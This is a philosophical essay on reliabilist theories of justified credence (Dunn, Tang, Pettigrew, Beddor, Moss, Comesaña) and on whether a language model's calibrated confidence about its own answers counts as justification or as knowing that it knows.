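A credence of 0.7 that it will rain is neither true nor false, so a process can't count as reliable by producing a high proportion of true credences. Weng Hong Tang's *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* (2016) shows that it is too crude to count how often the propositions that receive credences are true instead. Suppose it rains on 90% of days in some city, and a process gives rain a credence of 0.51 every day. In a month when it rains every day, all the propositions are true, but the credence of 0.51 is still far too low.

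Frank Ramsey had proposed a better measure in 1926. He judged a habit of thought by how close its degree of belief comes to the proportion of cases in which the habit leads to truth, and he judged single opinions by the habits behind them. For example, he concluded that if someone always thinks the same way about yellow toadstools, their confidence that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome should generally equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. Similarly, he held that the best confidence to place in a certain feeling of remembering depends on how often the event really happened when that feeling occurs. Tang (2025), in *Ramsey’s Reliabilism*, points out that the thinker has to match the frequency but doesn't have to know it.

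By Ramsey's standard, the base-rate predictor has an ideal habit, because it assigns 70% confidence to every answer and 70% of the answers are right.

Goldman considered a similar standard in 1986, as Jeffrey Dunn (2015) recounts in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*. He suggested that for credences, calibration could take the place of the proportion of true beliefs, but he rejected the proposal because a person can achieve perfect calibration just by predicting the base rate. If 70% of the propositions that a person has an opinion about are true, the person is perfectly calibrated if they give every one of them a credence of 0.7. Goldman thought it clearly wrong to call such a person perfectly reliable.

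### The Brier score as a measure of reliability

A reliabilist who shares Goldman's worry could define the reliability of a process by its average Brier score. The base-rate predictor, which scores 0.21, would then be less reliable than the two-level predictor, which scores 0.17. Dunn rejects this definition, using an example about birds.

One process responds to a blue patch in a tree with a credence of 0.95 that a blue jay is there. Few other things in trees are blue, so 95% of blue patches are blue jays. Another process responds to a red patch with a credence of 0.7 that a cardinal is there. Some red patches are berries, and 70% are cardinals. An altered version of the blue jay process gives a credence of only 0.6, although 95% of blue patches are still blue jays.

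| Process | Credence | Share true | Calibration term | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | 0.95 | 95% | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Cardinal | 0.70 | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Altered blue jay | 0.60 | 95% | 0.1225 | 0.0475 | 0.17 |

If a lower Brier score meant greater reliability, and greater reliability meant better justification, the altered blue jay process would produce better-justified credences than the cardinal process. Dunn finds this absurd, because no credence would be better than 0.7 for the cardinal process given only a red patch, whereas the altered blue jay process should be far more confident than it is.

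A defender of the Brier score could reply that reliabilists already accept such results. In bad conditions, none of a person's belief-forming processes may be very reliable, so few of their beliefs are justified. Dunn answers that someone with credences can respond to weak evidence by lowering them, while someone who can only believe or not believe has no good way to respond.

Dunn's explanation is that acquiring a lot of truth and being well calibrated go together for full beliefs but not for credences. If we treat a full belief as a credence of 1, a process whose beliefs are 95% true acquires a lot of truth and is also close to calibrated. A process that produces credences can be perfectly calibrated but far from the truth in each case. Dunn thinks reliability should track calibration, and he argues that every score that rewards higher credence in truths will be biased towards processes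 with easy tasks. For example, a perfectly calibrated process that always gives 0.6 has a Brier score of 0.24, while one that always gives 0.9 has a score of 0.09.

The bird examples show that the Brier score penalizes a process for having a hard task, but not that calibration alone should count once difficulty is removed. In Murphy's decomposition, difficulty appears in the uncertainty term, which is 0.0475 for both blue jay processes and 0.21 for the cardinal process. Subtracting it leaves the calibration term minus resolution, which is 0 for the original blue jay process and the cardinal process, and 0.1225 for the altered blue jay process. This measure matches Dunn's verdicts on all three, yet it still gives the two-level predictor a better score (−0.04) than the base-rate predictor (0). Dunn therefore needs a separate reason for leaving resolution out of reliability.

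### Calibration over actual and nearby cases

Dunn defines the reliability of a process in four steps:

1. Collect all the propositions to which the process actually gives a credence, and all those to which it would give one in nearby counterfactual situations.
2. Group these propositions by the credence they receive.
3. For each group, square the difference between the credence and the proportion of true propositions.
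4. Average the squares, weighting each group by its size.

The result is Murphy's calibration term, computed over more cases than any actual test contains. A perfectly reliable process scores 0.

Dunn includes the nearby cases to exclude luck. He imagines a professor who each day lies to the first, third and fifth students who ask him a question, and tells the truth to the second, fourth and sixth. Jane has always happened to have an even-numbered place in the queue. All the beliefs she got from him are true, but asking him isn't a reliable process. Dunn evaluates a process by keeping it fixed and varying its surroundings. He also keeps non-accidental regularities fixed, such as the professor's alternation, and varies accidental ones, such as Jane's place in the queue. He admits that this distinction is vague.

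Bas van Fraassen's notion of potential calibration, which Tang explains in *Reliabilism and Imprecise Credences*, also depends on more than a process's actual record. A process that produced a single credence of 0.7 and then stopped could still be potentially calibrated if 70% of the relevant propositions would have been true had it continued.

Dunn uses the nearby cases to answer Goldman. If it is just chance that 70% of the propositions a person has opinions about are true, the proportion in nearby cases won't be 70%, and a constant credence of 0.7 won't be perfectly reliable.

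This answer works less often than it seems to. Suppose the mix of easy and hard questions varies by accident, so the model gets 70 out of 100 right in one nearby situation, 82 in another and 58 in a third. The base-rate predictor is off by 12 points in two of the three. But Dunn's first step puts all the cases into one set, where the success rate is (70 + 82 + 58)/300 = 0.70, so the predictor still counts as perfectly reliable. Scoring each situation separately and then averaging the scores would penalize the predictor for this instability.

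Dunn accepts that some uninformative thinkers are perfectly reliable. Someone whose credences always cover both a proposition and its negation can assign 0.5 to all of them and be calibrated in every possible situation, because exactly half of the propositions will be true. He compares this person to someone who sees a tiger running towards them and believes only that either a tiger is running towards them or it isn't, which is a bad way to form beliefs but not an unreliable one.

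### Reliability and power

Another of Dunn's examples uses the same numbers as the base-rate and two-level predictors. A hospital has 100 patients with a swollen finger, and 70 of the fingers are broken. A coarse diagnostic process detects only the swelling and gives a credence of 0.7 that the finger is broken. A finer process also detects pain. It gives a credence of 0.9 for the 50 patients in a lot of pain, 45 of whom have a broken finger, and 0.5 for the 50 with minimal pain, 25 of whom do.

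If the 90% and 50% rates are stable but the overall 70% rate depended on which patients happened to come to the hospital, Dunn counts only the finer process as perfectly reliable. If all three rates are stable, both processes count as perfectly reliable.

A doctor would obviously choose the finer process, but Dunn argues that a measure of reliability need not reflect this, because reliability is only one of the virtues a process can have. Suppose one process produces beliefs of the form "this patient has a broken finger or a jammed finger", another produces beliefs of the form "this patient has a broken finger", and 90% of each process's beliefs are true. The more specific beliefs are harder to get right and more useful to a doctor, but the two processes are equally reliable.

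Goldman used "power" for the capacity of a process to produce true beliefs in answer to a high proportion of the questions one wants answered. Dunn tentatively suggests that refinement measures something similar for credences. The finer process has a refinement of 0.17 and the coarse one 0.21, where lower is better, so on this measure the finer process has more power but is no more reliable.

The comparison with full beliefs gives Dunn his reason for keeping resolution out of reliability, but it leaves open whether a reliable credence is always justified. A referee raised the case of a doctor who could use either process but relies on the coarse one. The doctor can tell that a patient is in a lot of pain but still gives a credence of 0.7. If reliability were enough for justification, this credence would be fully justified. Dunn doesn't take a firm position, but he finds it plausible that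 the doctor would be more justified in using the finer process, because it uses all the evidence that the coarse one does and more. He regards this as a complication in how reliability relates to justification, and keeps his definition of reliability.

### Evidence that the thinker ignores

Tang's definition of justified credence rules out the doctor's mistake. His example is a forecaster who knows that it rains on 20% of days in a city and announces a 20% chance of rain every day, without looking at the latest weather data. She is calibrated, but if she receives strong evidence of rain and ignores it, her credence of 0.2 is no longer justified.

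Tang's account adapts William Alston's theory of justified belief. Alston held that a belief is justified if its ground makes it very likely to be true, where the ground is the psychological state, such as a visual experience or a memory, from which the thinker forms the belief. "Likely" here refers to frequency over similar cases, including hypothetical ones. For Tang, a credence of x in a proposition is justified if and only if:

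- the thinker bases it on some ground g, and the probability that the proposition is true, given that ground, is approximately x; and
- the thinker has no more inclusive ground for which that probability is not approximately x.

Richard Pettigrew, in *What is justified credence?* (2018), uses an urn of 100 numbered balls, half white and half black, to show why the condition on more inclusive grounds is needed. Someone draws ball 73 and sees that it is white, but bases their credence that it is white only on its number, and so sets it at 0.5. This credence matches the probability given its ground, because half of the balls are white. But the person has also seen the colour, and the probability given both the number and the colour is close to 1.

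Tang judges whether a credence is justified by frequencies over similar cases, not by the objective chance of each proposition. In his example, Jack tells the truth 60% of the time and otherwise lies, about matters that are already settled. Each thing Jack asserts has an objective probability of either 1 or 0, but a credence of 0.6 based on his word is still justified. Similarly, when a model predicts its own correctness, its answer to a factual question is already right or wrong, but a credence of 0.7 in that answer can be justified if 70% of the answers given on the same ground are right.

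The base-rate predictor satisfies both of Tang's conditions if the model's only evidence is its record of past success. Suppose the model also has evidence of whether a question is easy or hard, and gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. A credence of 0.7 is then unjustified for every question, even though it is still perfectly calibrated overall.

The two-level predictor can fail in the same way. In the earlier example of grouping loss, 40 of its 50 answers at 0.9 were certain to be right and the other 10 had an even chance. Confidence of 0.9 is unjustified for all 50 if the model registers this difference, and justified for all 50 if it doesn't. Tang's conditions thus require confidence to reflect whatever relevant differences the thinker has registered, so there should be almost no grouping loss relative to the thinker's own information. They don't require any particular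 amount of resolution.

### Doxastic and propositional justification

Pettigrew objects that Tang's second condition makes arbitrary distinctions. In his example, someone rolls a fair die and gives two people information about the result. One person learns two separate facts, that the number is less than 4 and that it is greater than 1. The other learns the single fact that it is 2 or 3. Both have a credence of 0.5 that the number is even, and both base it only on the fact that the die is fair.

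Both people have the same total information, and given that information the probability of an even number is 1/2. But the person who received it in pieces also has the ground "the die is fair and the number is less than 4", and given that ground alone the probability is 1/3. By Tang's conditions, that person's credence is unjustified and the other person's is justified. Pettigrew sees no reason to treat them differently.

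He concludes that Tang has run two kinds of justification together. Philosophers call a belief doxastically justified if the believer is justified in holding it as they actually do. Propositional justification concerns whether there is justification for a belief, whether or not anyone holds it. Pettigrew applies the distinction to credences as follows:

- A credence of x is doxastically justified if the probability of the proposition, given the ground on which the thinker actually bases the credence, is approximately x.
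- A credence of x is propositionally justified if the probability of the proposition, given the most inclusive ground the thinker has, is approximately x.

The two people with the die have both kinds of justification, while the person with the urn has only doxastic justification. A base-rate predictor that ignores differences in difficulty it has registered is in the same position as the person with the urn.

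How much credit this gives the predictor is debatable. Tang modelled his second condition on a definition by Richard Feldman and Earl Conee, which also requires a doxastically justified attitude to fit the thinker's wider evidence. By their standard, the person with the urn would have neither kind of justification. In Pettigrew's weaker sense, the predictor is justified because it draws the right conclusion from the little evidence it uses.

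### The generality problem

These accounts all depend on which cases belong to the same process, and any credence belongs to many processes. Suppose someone sees red cloth on a desk and forms a high credence that it is there. The process that produced this credence might be one that works the same way in all lighting, or one that would have produced a lower credence in bad light, and the two can differ in reliability. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and it affects every form of reliabilism. In the running example, two descriptions fit what the base-rate predictor does with a hard question. "Give 0.7 to any answer" describes a perfectly calibrated process, while "give 0.7 to answers to hard questions" describes one that is 20 points too confident.

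Pettigrew adopts a solution from Juan Comesaña. Two people can have the same evidence and the same belief, yet only one is justified if the other believes it out of wishful thinking. Any theory of justification therefore needs the notion of a ground, and a reliabilist can use that notion to identify the relevant process as the one that produces a credence of x in proposition X on ground g.

Pettigrew then argues that Dunn's and Tang's accounts coincide. A process picked out in this way produces only one credence, x, in X, so it is calibrated if X is true in a proportion x of the nearby cases where it operates, which are those where the thinker has ground g. This proportion is roughly the probability of X given g, so Dunn's requirement that the process be calibrated becomes Tang's requirement that the credence match this probability. Using the thinker's most inclusive ground in both accounts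 gives the same result for propositional justification.

The argument requires the proposition to stay the same across the nearby cases, and Tang explicitly rejects this requirement. In his example, a student named Ida hears her biology teacher say that Darwin was born in 1809 and forms a credence of 0.9 in that claim. Darwin's year of birth doesn't vary between similar cases, so the share would be either 1 or 0, and no intermediate credence could be justified. Tang therefore also counts Ida's credences in other things the teacher says about Darwin. His account agrees with Dunn's only if both group propositions in the same way.

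For self-predictions, the choice of how broadly to define the process can change whether a credence is justified. If the process covers only one question, the relevant share is the model's success rate over repeated attempts at that question. When the model's success rate is 90% on each easy question and 50% on each hard one, a credence of 0.7 is unjustified for every question, even if the model can't tell easy from hard. Treating each question as its own process amounts to requiring calibration within groups of one question.

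Tang prefers Alston's answer, on which the psychological mechanism that formed the belief determines the relevant process. If Ida's mechanism responds to her biology teacher's statements about Darwin, regardless of the pitch of the teacher's voice, then those statements are the relevant cases. Tang acknowledges that this answer assumes a definite mechanism formed each belief.

Alston's answer is lenient toward the base-rate predictor. The predictor responds to no feature of the question, so all questions belong to one process, and that process is calibrated. More generally, cases fall in the same class when a thinker ignores the difference between them. Someone who accepts Alston's answer therefore needs something like Tang's condition on more inclusive grounds to criticize a thinker for ignoring evidence.

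### Why justified credences are worth having

Pettigrew argues that neither Dunn nor Tang explains why we should care about having justified credences, even if they have correctly identified which credences are justified. He calls this the connection problem. A credence based on a particular ground could match many quantities, such as the proportion of people with that ground who form a credence in the proposition. Matching the probability of the proposition seems more important, but neither account explains why. Pettigrew doesn't think calibration is valuable in itself, because someone can achieve it too easily by assigning 0.5 to every proposition and its negation.

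Pettigrew's own account evaluates credences by their accuracy, so a higher credence is better if the proposition is true, and a lower one is better if it is false. A credence is doxastically justified if, given the ground on which the thinker bases it, no other credence would have a much higher expected accuracy. If the measure of accuracy is continuous and strictly proper, the credence with the highest expected accuracy is the probability of the proposition given that ground. The same credences therefore count as justified on this account as on his versions of Dunn's and Tang's accounts, but for a different reason.

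This also answers Dunn's complaint about the Brier score. If a thinker's only ground is a red patch, the expected penalty for a credence of x that a cardinal is there is (x − 0.7)² + 0.21. A credence of 0.7 has the lowest possible penalty on that ground, 0.21, so it is justified. The altered blue jay process has an expected penalty of only 0.17, but a different credence on the same ground would have a penalty of 0.0475, so its credence of 0.6 is unjustified. Pettigrew's account compares only credences that a thinker could have on the same ground, so it doesn't compare the blue jay credence with the cardinal one.

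Tang had considered a similar repair, on which a credence is perfectly justified if the process that produced it has the lowest average Brier score of all available processes. He found no good meaning for "available". If every physically possible process is available, hardly any intermediate credence is justified. If only processes within the thinker's abilities are available, a person who can't follow a simple logical inference would be perfectly justified in ignoring it. In Pettigrew's version, a process is available to anyone who has its ground.

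Ramsey's work suggests a practical answer to the connection problem. In Tang's reconstruction, people act on their credences, and if those credences don't match the frequencies, the choices that seem best to them will tend to turn out worse in the long run. But practical benefit also favours the finer ground, since the two-level predictor led to smaller losses than the base-rate predictor in the earlier example of reviews and wrong actions. Accuracy favours it too, since the two-level predictor had the better Brier score. Both considerations therefore give a model with the finer ground a reason to use it, but they don't make a model without that ground unjustified.

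### Beddor's Bayesian version

Bob Beddor (2026) argues in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* that reliabilists should combine their view with Bayesianism. Bayesians hold that rational credences obey the laws of probability and that a thinker who learns something should conditionalize, adopting the credences they previously had on the supposition that it was true. In its most permissive form, Bayesianism puts no further limits on a person's starting credences, or priors, so someone could start out certain that the moon is made of green cheese and still count as rational.

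Beddor uses reliability to restrict priors. A prior is justified only if its average accuracy across relevantly similar situations is high enough. Later credences are justified only if the thinker's way of updating is reliable enough, also measured by average accuracy. He suggests that "enough" means the best the thinker can achieve. He criticizes Dunn, Tang and Pettigrew because their accounts allow a person's credences to be fully justified while violating Bayesian norms.

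In one of Beddor's examples, it is raining in half of the relevantly similar situations, and a glance out of the window gives the right impression 90% of the time. If accuracy is 1 minus the Brier penalty, someone who looks and then sets their credence in rain to 0.9 or 0.1 accordingly has an average accuracy of 0.91, while someone who looks but stays at 0.5 averages 0.75. Beddor calls the second way of updating "dogmatic", and it is unjustified because the thinker could have used a better one.

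When a model's record is the only evidence, 0.7 is the best prior for the correctness of its next answer, with an average accuracy of 0.79. If there is then evidence of the question's difficulty, moving to 0.9 for an easy question or 0.5 for a hard one raises the average to 0.83, so staying at 0.7 is dogmatic. Beddor's measure is the kind that Dunn rejected, but Beddor's threshold depends on what the thinker can achieve, so a hard task doesn't by itself make a credence unjustified.

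Beddor and Tang differ about thinkers who have relevant information but can't use it. Beddor allows that limits of memory and computation can make the ideal way of updating unavailable, and that a cruder one may then be good enough. Under Tang's condition, a thinker who has a more inclusive ground is unjustified in ignoring it, even if they couldn't have done better.

### The base-rate predictor's grounds

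The accounts differ most on a base-rate predictor that ignores information the model has. The table assumes a stable overall success rate of 70% and treats all questions as belonging to one process unless the model bases its confidence on a difference between them.

| Account | Model has only its record of past success | Model also registers difficulty, but its confidence ignores it |
|---|---|---|
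| Goldman's 1986 proposal | Perfectly calibrated | Perfectly calibrated |
| Dunn | Perfectly reliable | Perfectly reliable, but plausibly less justified than it could be |
| Tang | Justified | Unjustified |
| Pettigrew, doxastic | Justified | Justified |
| Pettigrew, propositional | Justified | Unjustified |
| Beddor | Justified | Unjustified, if the model is able to use the information |

Language models can be in the situation in the right-hand column. On HotpotQA, the model that Damani and colleagues trained only for correctness in effect stated 100% confidence in every answer. Recalibration would turn it into a base-rate predictor. But the average probability of the answer's tokens ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, so the success rate must have varied with that probability. The model computed something that distinguished its better answers from its worse ones, but its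 stated confidence did not reflect it.

It is harder to decide whether this counts as a ground that the model had. Alston's grounds are psychological states that a thinker can form beliefs from, and a quantity that a researcher can calculate from a model's outputs need not be one. It would be a better candidate if the model could use it when stating its confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward for accurate confidence, its stated confidence came to rank answers almost as well as the token probabilities had. This suggests that a model can learn to use such information, but not that the original model already could.

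Agreement among sampled answers is a weaker candidate for the ground of a model's confidence. It often ranks answers better than stated confidence does, but it exists only after someone samples the model several times. On Tang's account, a model that has answered only once can therefore have justified confidence that doesn't reflect this agreement.

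## Whether calibration is enough for knowing that one knows

A base-rate predictor's confidence can be justified if the model has no evidence beyond its past record. If that confidence can also be knowledge, then a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones might still know something about its own knowledge. The best argument for this has three premises:

1. A self-prediction is a credence about the model's own success.
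2. A credence can be knowledge if a reliable process produced it.
3. A process that produces credences is reliable if those credences are calibrated.

It follows that a calibrated self-predictor can know that it has succeeded, which is second-order knowledge. The premises don't require resolution or discrimination, so the base-rate predictor would qualify.

The premise that a self-prediction is a credence is easy enough to grant if the argument is limited to models whose confidence guides their choices. Philosophers usually expect credences to guide action, but the models that Ghosh and colleagues tested often declined to answer questions on which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. The other two premises need more defence.

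### Credences as knowledge

Most philosophers have treated knowledge as a kind of full belief. Moss (2018) argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* that a credence, such as a credence of 0.4 that it is raining, can be knowledge in just the same way as a full belief.

The main technical idea is probabilistic content, which Easwaran (2018), in a review of *Probabilistic Knowledge*, explains as a set of probability spaces. Each space consists of some possible worlds and a probability function over them. The content of "Paris is probably the largest city in Europe" is the set of all spaces in which this is more likely than not, and a thinker believes it if their own probabilities belong to the set. The content of "this answer is 70% likely to be right" is the set of all spaces in which the answer has a 0.7 probability of being right.

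Nobody can know something false, and a given answer is simply right or wrong, so it is unclear in what sense it could be true that the answer is 70% likely to be right. Moss argues that no account in terms of objective probabilities works for such claims. If she is right, the claim can't be true just because the model gets 70% of such answers right. That explanation would have helped the argument, since it would make every calibrated credence true. According to Easwaran, Moss relies instead on a form of expressivism, which is roughly the view that calling a probabilistic claim true expresses agreement with it and doesn't report a further fact. On this view, calibration doesn't make a credence true.

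Moss also claims only that credences can be knowledge, and a calibrated credence may lack something else that knowledge requires. *Probabilistic Knowledge and Cognitive Ability*, which builds on an earlier paper by Moss, holds that a credence is knowledge only if its accuracy comes from the thinker's ability or skill. This is a reason to distinguish two base-rate predictors. One arrives at 0.7 by counting graded answers, while the other gives 0.7 because its designer typed in that number before any test, and it happens to match the share of correct answers. Both are perfectly calibrated on the 100 questions, but only the first is a plausible candidate for knowledge. A defender of the argument could respond by also requiring calibration in nearby situations, as Dunn does.

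The generality problem arises here too, because calibration depends on which cases count as similar. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011), someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and every second toss lands heads. If all 1,000 predictions of heads count as similar, a credence of 0.5 in each is perfectly calibrated, although anyone who noticed the pattern could be certain about every toss. Philosophers who treat calibration as an epistemic goal regard the grouping of propositions as part of the thinker's epistemic state, along with the credences, and don't claim that only one grouping is correct. On this view, a base-rate predictor that groups all its answers together counts as calibrated, regardless of the patterns it overlooks.

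### Probably right, right, and known

If all three premises are true, the model knows that its answer to a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" is 70% likely to be right. This is less than knowing that the answer is right. In Moss's framework, the content of "this answer is right" contains only probability spaces in which the answer can't be wrong. A model with a credence of 0.7 leaves open the possibility that it is wrong, so it doesn't even believe that the answer is right.

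Ordinary speech is less strict. Easwaran looked up the largest city in Europe in several sources and would normally say that he knows it is Paris, though he may not have ruled out every possibility that London is larger. Moss compares such claims to saying that a meeting starts at precisely 3:00, which nobody takes to mean accurate to the microsecond. By this standard, a credence of 0.99 might be close enough to certainty to count as believing that the answer is right, but a credence of 0.7 clearly isn't.

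A model can also be right without knowing the answer, because it may have guessed. Suppose each of the 100 questions has four options, and the model knows 60 of the answers and guesses at random on the other 40. On average, it will guess 10 of those correctly, for a total of 70 right answers. The base-rate predictor's 0.7 is then calibrated as the probability that an answer is right, but it is 10 percentage points too high as the probability that the model knows the answer.

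Measures of discrimination have the same limitation. A predictor that gave a confidence of 1 to the 60 known answers and 0.25 to the 40 guesses would be calibrated and would reflect exactly what the model knows. Yet its AUROC would be 0.93, because the 10 lucky guesses get the same confidence as the 30 unlucky ones. An AUROC of 1 would require ranking the lucky guesses above the unlucky ones, and being able to tell known answers from guesses doesn't help with that.

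The labels that Kadavath and colleagues used to train their P(IK) predictor mix knowledge with lucky guesses. If the model guesses at random on a question with four options, about 7 or 8 of every 30 labels will still be "I know". To measure AUROC, they used a stricter standard that counts a question as known only if more than half of the samples are right, which excludes almost all random guesses.

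A model could instead be calibrated about whether it knows the answer. In the example with 40 guesses, a base-rate predictor of this kind would output 0.6 every time. If that credence counts as knowledge, the model knows that it is 60% likely to know the answer. But it can know this about a question even when it doesn't know the answer, so this knowledge isn't enough for knowing that one knows.

### Lotteries and a success rate of 99%

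A defender of the argument might blame the low success rate. Suppose instead that the model gets 99 of the 100 questions right and gives each answer a confidence of 0.99. It is still a base-rate predictor, with an AUROC of 0.5, but 0.99 is close enough to 1 that we might say it believes each answer is right. That belief is true for 99 of the 100 answers.

The model resembles the lottery ticket holder in an example from Enoch, Spectre and Fisher's *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). The ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and the draw has taken place, but the holder has not heard the result. The holder may know that the ticket is very unlikely to have won. Most people would still deny that the holder knows it has lost, even if it has.

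A second person has a ticket in a lottery with odds of one in a thousand and doesn't find their numbers among the winning ones in the newspaper. Newspapers occasionally make mistakes, so suppose the chance that this ticket won, given the newspaper's report, is also one in a million. Most people would say this person does know that the ticket has lost. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference.

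Enoch and colleagues explain the difference by asking what each person would have believed if their ticket had won. The person with only the odds would still have believed that it had lost. The other person would probably have seen the winning numbers in the newspaper and changed their mind. A belief is sensitive if the thinker would most probably not have held it had it been false, so only the newspaper reader's belief is sensitive. The base-rate predictor is like the person with only the odds, since it would have given the answer a probability of 0.99 even if the answer had been wrong.

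This doesn't rule out knowledge of the kind Moss defends. Enoch and colleagues themselves allow that the ticket holder may know that winning is very unlikely, and the model may likewise know that its answer is very probably right. But the lottery case shows that knowing an answer is probably right isn't enough for knowing that it is right, however high the success rate.

### Statistical evidence in court

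Legal scholars face a version of the same problem, and one well-known example uses the same numbers as the running example. A bus causes harm, and the question is whether it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In one version, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time identifies it as a Blue Bus. In the other, nobody saw whose bus it was, but the company owns about 70% of the buses in the area. Courts accept the eyewitness's testimony but typically refuse to find against the company on its market share alone.

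A higher percentage doesn't seem to help. In another case that Enoch and colleagues discuss, 1,000 people attend an event at a stadium, but only ten bought tickets. Any given spectator, say John, is 99% likely to have got in without paying, but convicting him on this basis alone seems wrong. According to Ross, psychologists have confirmed that people make such judgements and call this the Wells effect.

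Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, tries to identify what is missing. In her first example, a cab weaving across the road forces Mrs Smith to swerve into a parked car. She didn't see the cab's colour, but Red Cab operated six out of ten cabs in town that night. In the second, Tice and Simonson independently shoot at the same man, Tice with 95 pellets and Simonson with five, and a single pellet kills him. That pellet is 95% likely to be Tice's, yet Thomson expects her readers to be uneasy about convicting him of murder.

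Thomson suspects that people want evidence with the right causal connection to what it is evidence for. If a witness said that the cab looked red, the cab's color would explain why it looked that way. If Red Cab had held a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party would explain why one of them caused the accident. Such evidence needn't make the claim more probable than statistics would, since eyewitnesses can be quite unreliable. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare interpret its value as making a correct verdict more than just luck.

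A model's track record, however, may have this causal connection. Thomson allows that statistics can have it. Suppose an applicant claims that an organization refused to hire him because of his race, and shows that the racial composition of its workforce differs widely from that of the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both the statistics and the refusal. Similarly, a model's good memory for geography would explain both its past success on geography questions and its success on the present one. Red Cab's share of the cabs has no such connection with the accident. On Thomson's account, then, a base-rate predictor may have better evidence than a lottery ticket holder, even though its belief that the answer is right is just as insensitive.

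Enoch and colleagues offer a related test based on mistakes. If a court relies on market share and the bus turns out to belong to another company, there is nothing more to explain, since the court knew it would be wrong about 30% of the time. If the court relies on an eyewitness who turns out to be wrong, we want to know what happened, such as whether it was dark. An error at a constant confidence of 0.99 is like the first mistake, because we might ask why the model gave the wrong answer, but not why the predictor gave it 0.99.

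They claim only that a sensitive belief is better than an insensitive one, all else being equal, not that knowledge requires sensitivity. They also don't think courts should sacrifice accuracy for sensitivity. They ask readers whether they would choose for their children a legal system that convicts only on evidence that meets high epistemic standards or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. Someone choosing between language models could also reasonably prefer a model that is right 99% of the time without discrimination to a less accurate one with better insight. That preference would show that accuracy is valuable, but not that the more accurate model knows which of its answers are right.

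Moss, by contrast, argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge and Legal Proof* (2018) that proof by a preponderance of the evidence, a common standard in civil cases, requires a credence above 0.5 that is also knowledge. Market share might therefore justify a credence of 0.7 that doesn't meet the legal standard. As Easwaran describes her explanation, we can know that a bird is yellow because 90% of the birds that make that sound are yellow, but we can't know that a person at a rodeo stole their seat because 90% of the people there did. On this explanation, the cases differ because morality or the law requires us to take seriously the possibility that a person differs from the group.

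A model's answer seems more like the bird, because we don't owe it the fairness we owe a defendant. But someone who asks whether this particular answer is right may already be taking seriously the possibility that it is an exception. In Moss's theory, context determines which possibilities matter, and Easwaran thinks the most troubling open question for the theory is how context does this.

### Comesaña's reply for reliabilists

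Lottery cases look especially bad for reliabilists, because a thinker can make a belief as reliable as they like by choosing a lottery with enough tickets. Comesaña, in *What Lottery Problem for Reliabilism?*, replies that most of the problems these cases raise are not special to reliabilism. For example, someone who accepts of each ticket that it will lose seems committed to accepting that they all will, but every theory that connects full beliefs with degrees of belief has to deal with this puzzle. A model that accepts each of its 100 answers as right, while knowing that about one of them is wrong, is in the same position.

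Comesaña points out that reliabilism is a theory of justification, and that philosophers widely accept that the ticket holder's belief is justified. If the belief is also true and nothing misleading is going on, but the ticket holder still doesn't know, then justification and truth aren't enough for knowledge, even without the misleading circumstances that philosophers usually use to show this. That is a problem for a theory of knowledge, not for reliabilism about justification, but it is also a problem for the argument from calibration, which infers knowledge from reliability.

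Jonathan Adler raised a harder case, in which exactly one in every 1,000 of a company's widgets is defective. Smith stamps every widget "OK" while playing a video game, and is right 999 times out of 1,000. Jones carefully tests each widget with a detector that is wrong 3 times out of 1,000. Adler thinks that Smith's method is more reliable, but that Jones is better justified.

Comesaña replies that the second method is actually more reliable if the error rate means what it appears to mean, which is that the detector misclassifies 0.3% of good widgets and 0.3% of defective ones. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a widget is good if the detector reads "OK" is

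(0.999 · 0.997) / (0.999 · 0.997 + 0.001 · 0.003) = 0.999997

which is higher than Smith's 0.999. The figure of 0.003 could instead mean that 0.3% of the widgets that Jones stamps "OK" are defective. But then the detector must be terrible. It might, for instance, pass only 35% of the good widgets and 99.9% of the defective ones. Few people would still think that Jones is better justified.

This handles the comparison, but Smith is still justified under it. For those who think he isn't, Comesaña offers two other definitions of reliability. One is how much the evidence raises the probability of the belief. The other is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of having the evidence if the belief is true divided by the probability of having it if the belief is false. The table also applies these measures to the running example, where the belief is that the answer is right and the evidence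 is the predictor's confidence.

| Evidence | Probability that the belief is true | Increase in probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith: one widget in 1,000 is defective | 0.999 | 0 | 1 |
| Jones: the detector reads "OK" | 0.999997 | 0.000997 | 332 |
| Base-rate predictor gives 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Two-level predictor gives 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3.9 |

The base-rate predictor's likelihood ratio would still be 1 if its success rate were 99% or 99.9999%, because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. For the two-level predictor, the ratio is (45/70)/(5/30), which is the slope of the first segment of its ROC curve. Comesaña's likelihood ratio therefore makes discrimination part of the definition of reliability.

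A high likelihood ratio isn't enough on its own. When Jones's detector reads "defective", the ratio in favour of a defect is also 332, but defects are so rare that about three out of four widgets with this reading are fine. Comesaña agrees that Jones shouldn't believe the detector. A reliabilist who wants to deny that Smith is justified should probably require both a high probability and a high likelihood ratio. Calibration at 0.99 guarantees only the high probability.

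Comesaña doesn't decide whether Smith is justified. If he is, then a base-rate predictor with a 99% success rate is also justified in believing that its answer is right, but the lottery case suggests that this belief isn't knowledge. If Smith isn't justified, then calibration isn't enough even to justify the predictor's belief.

### Treating oneself as a thermometer

Some philosophers consider calibration important for a different reason, which concerns higher-order evidence. This is evidence about how well one's own thinking works, such as the discovery that one's past answers were often wrong. According to calibrationism, confidence in one's answer should equal one's expected reliability. If a model assigns equal probability to success rates of 60% and 80%, its expected reliability is 70%, so its confidence should also be 70%.

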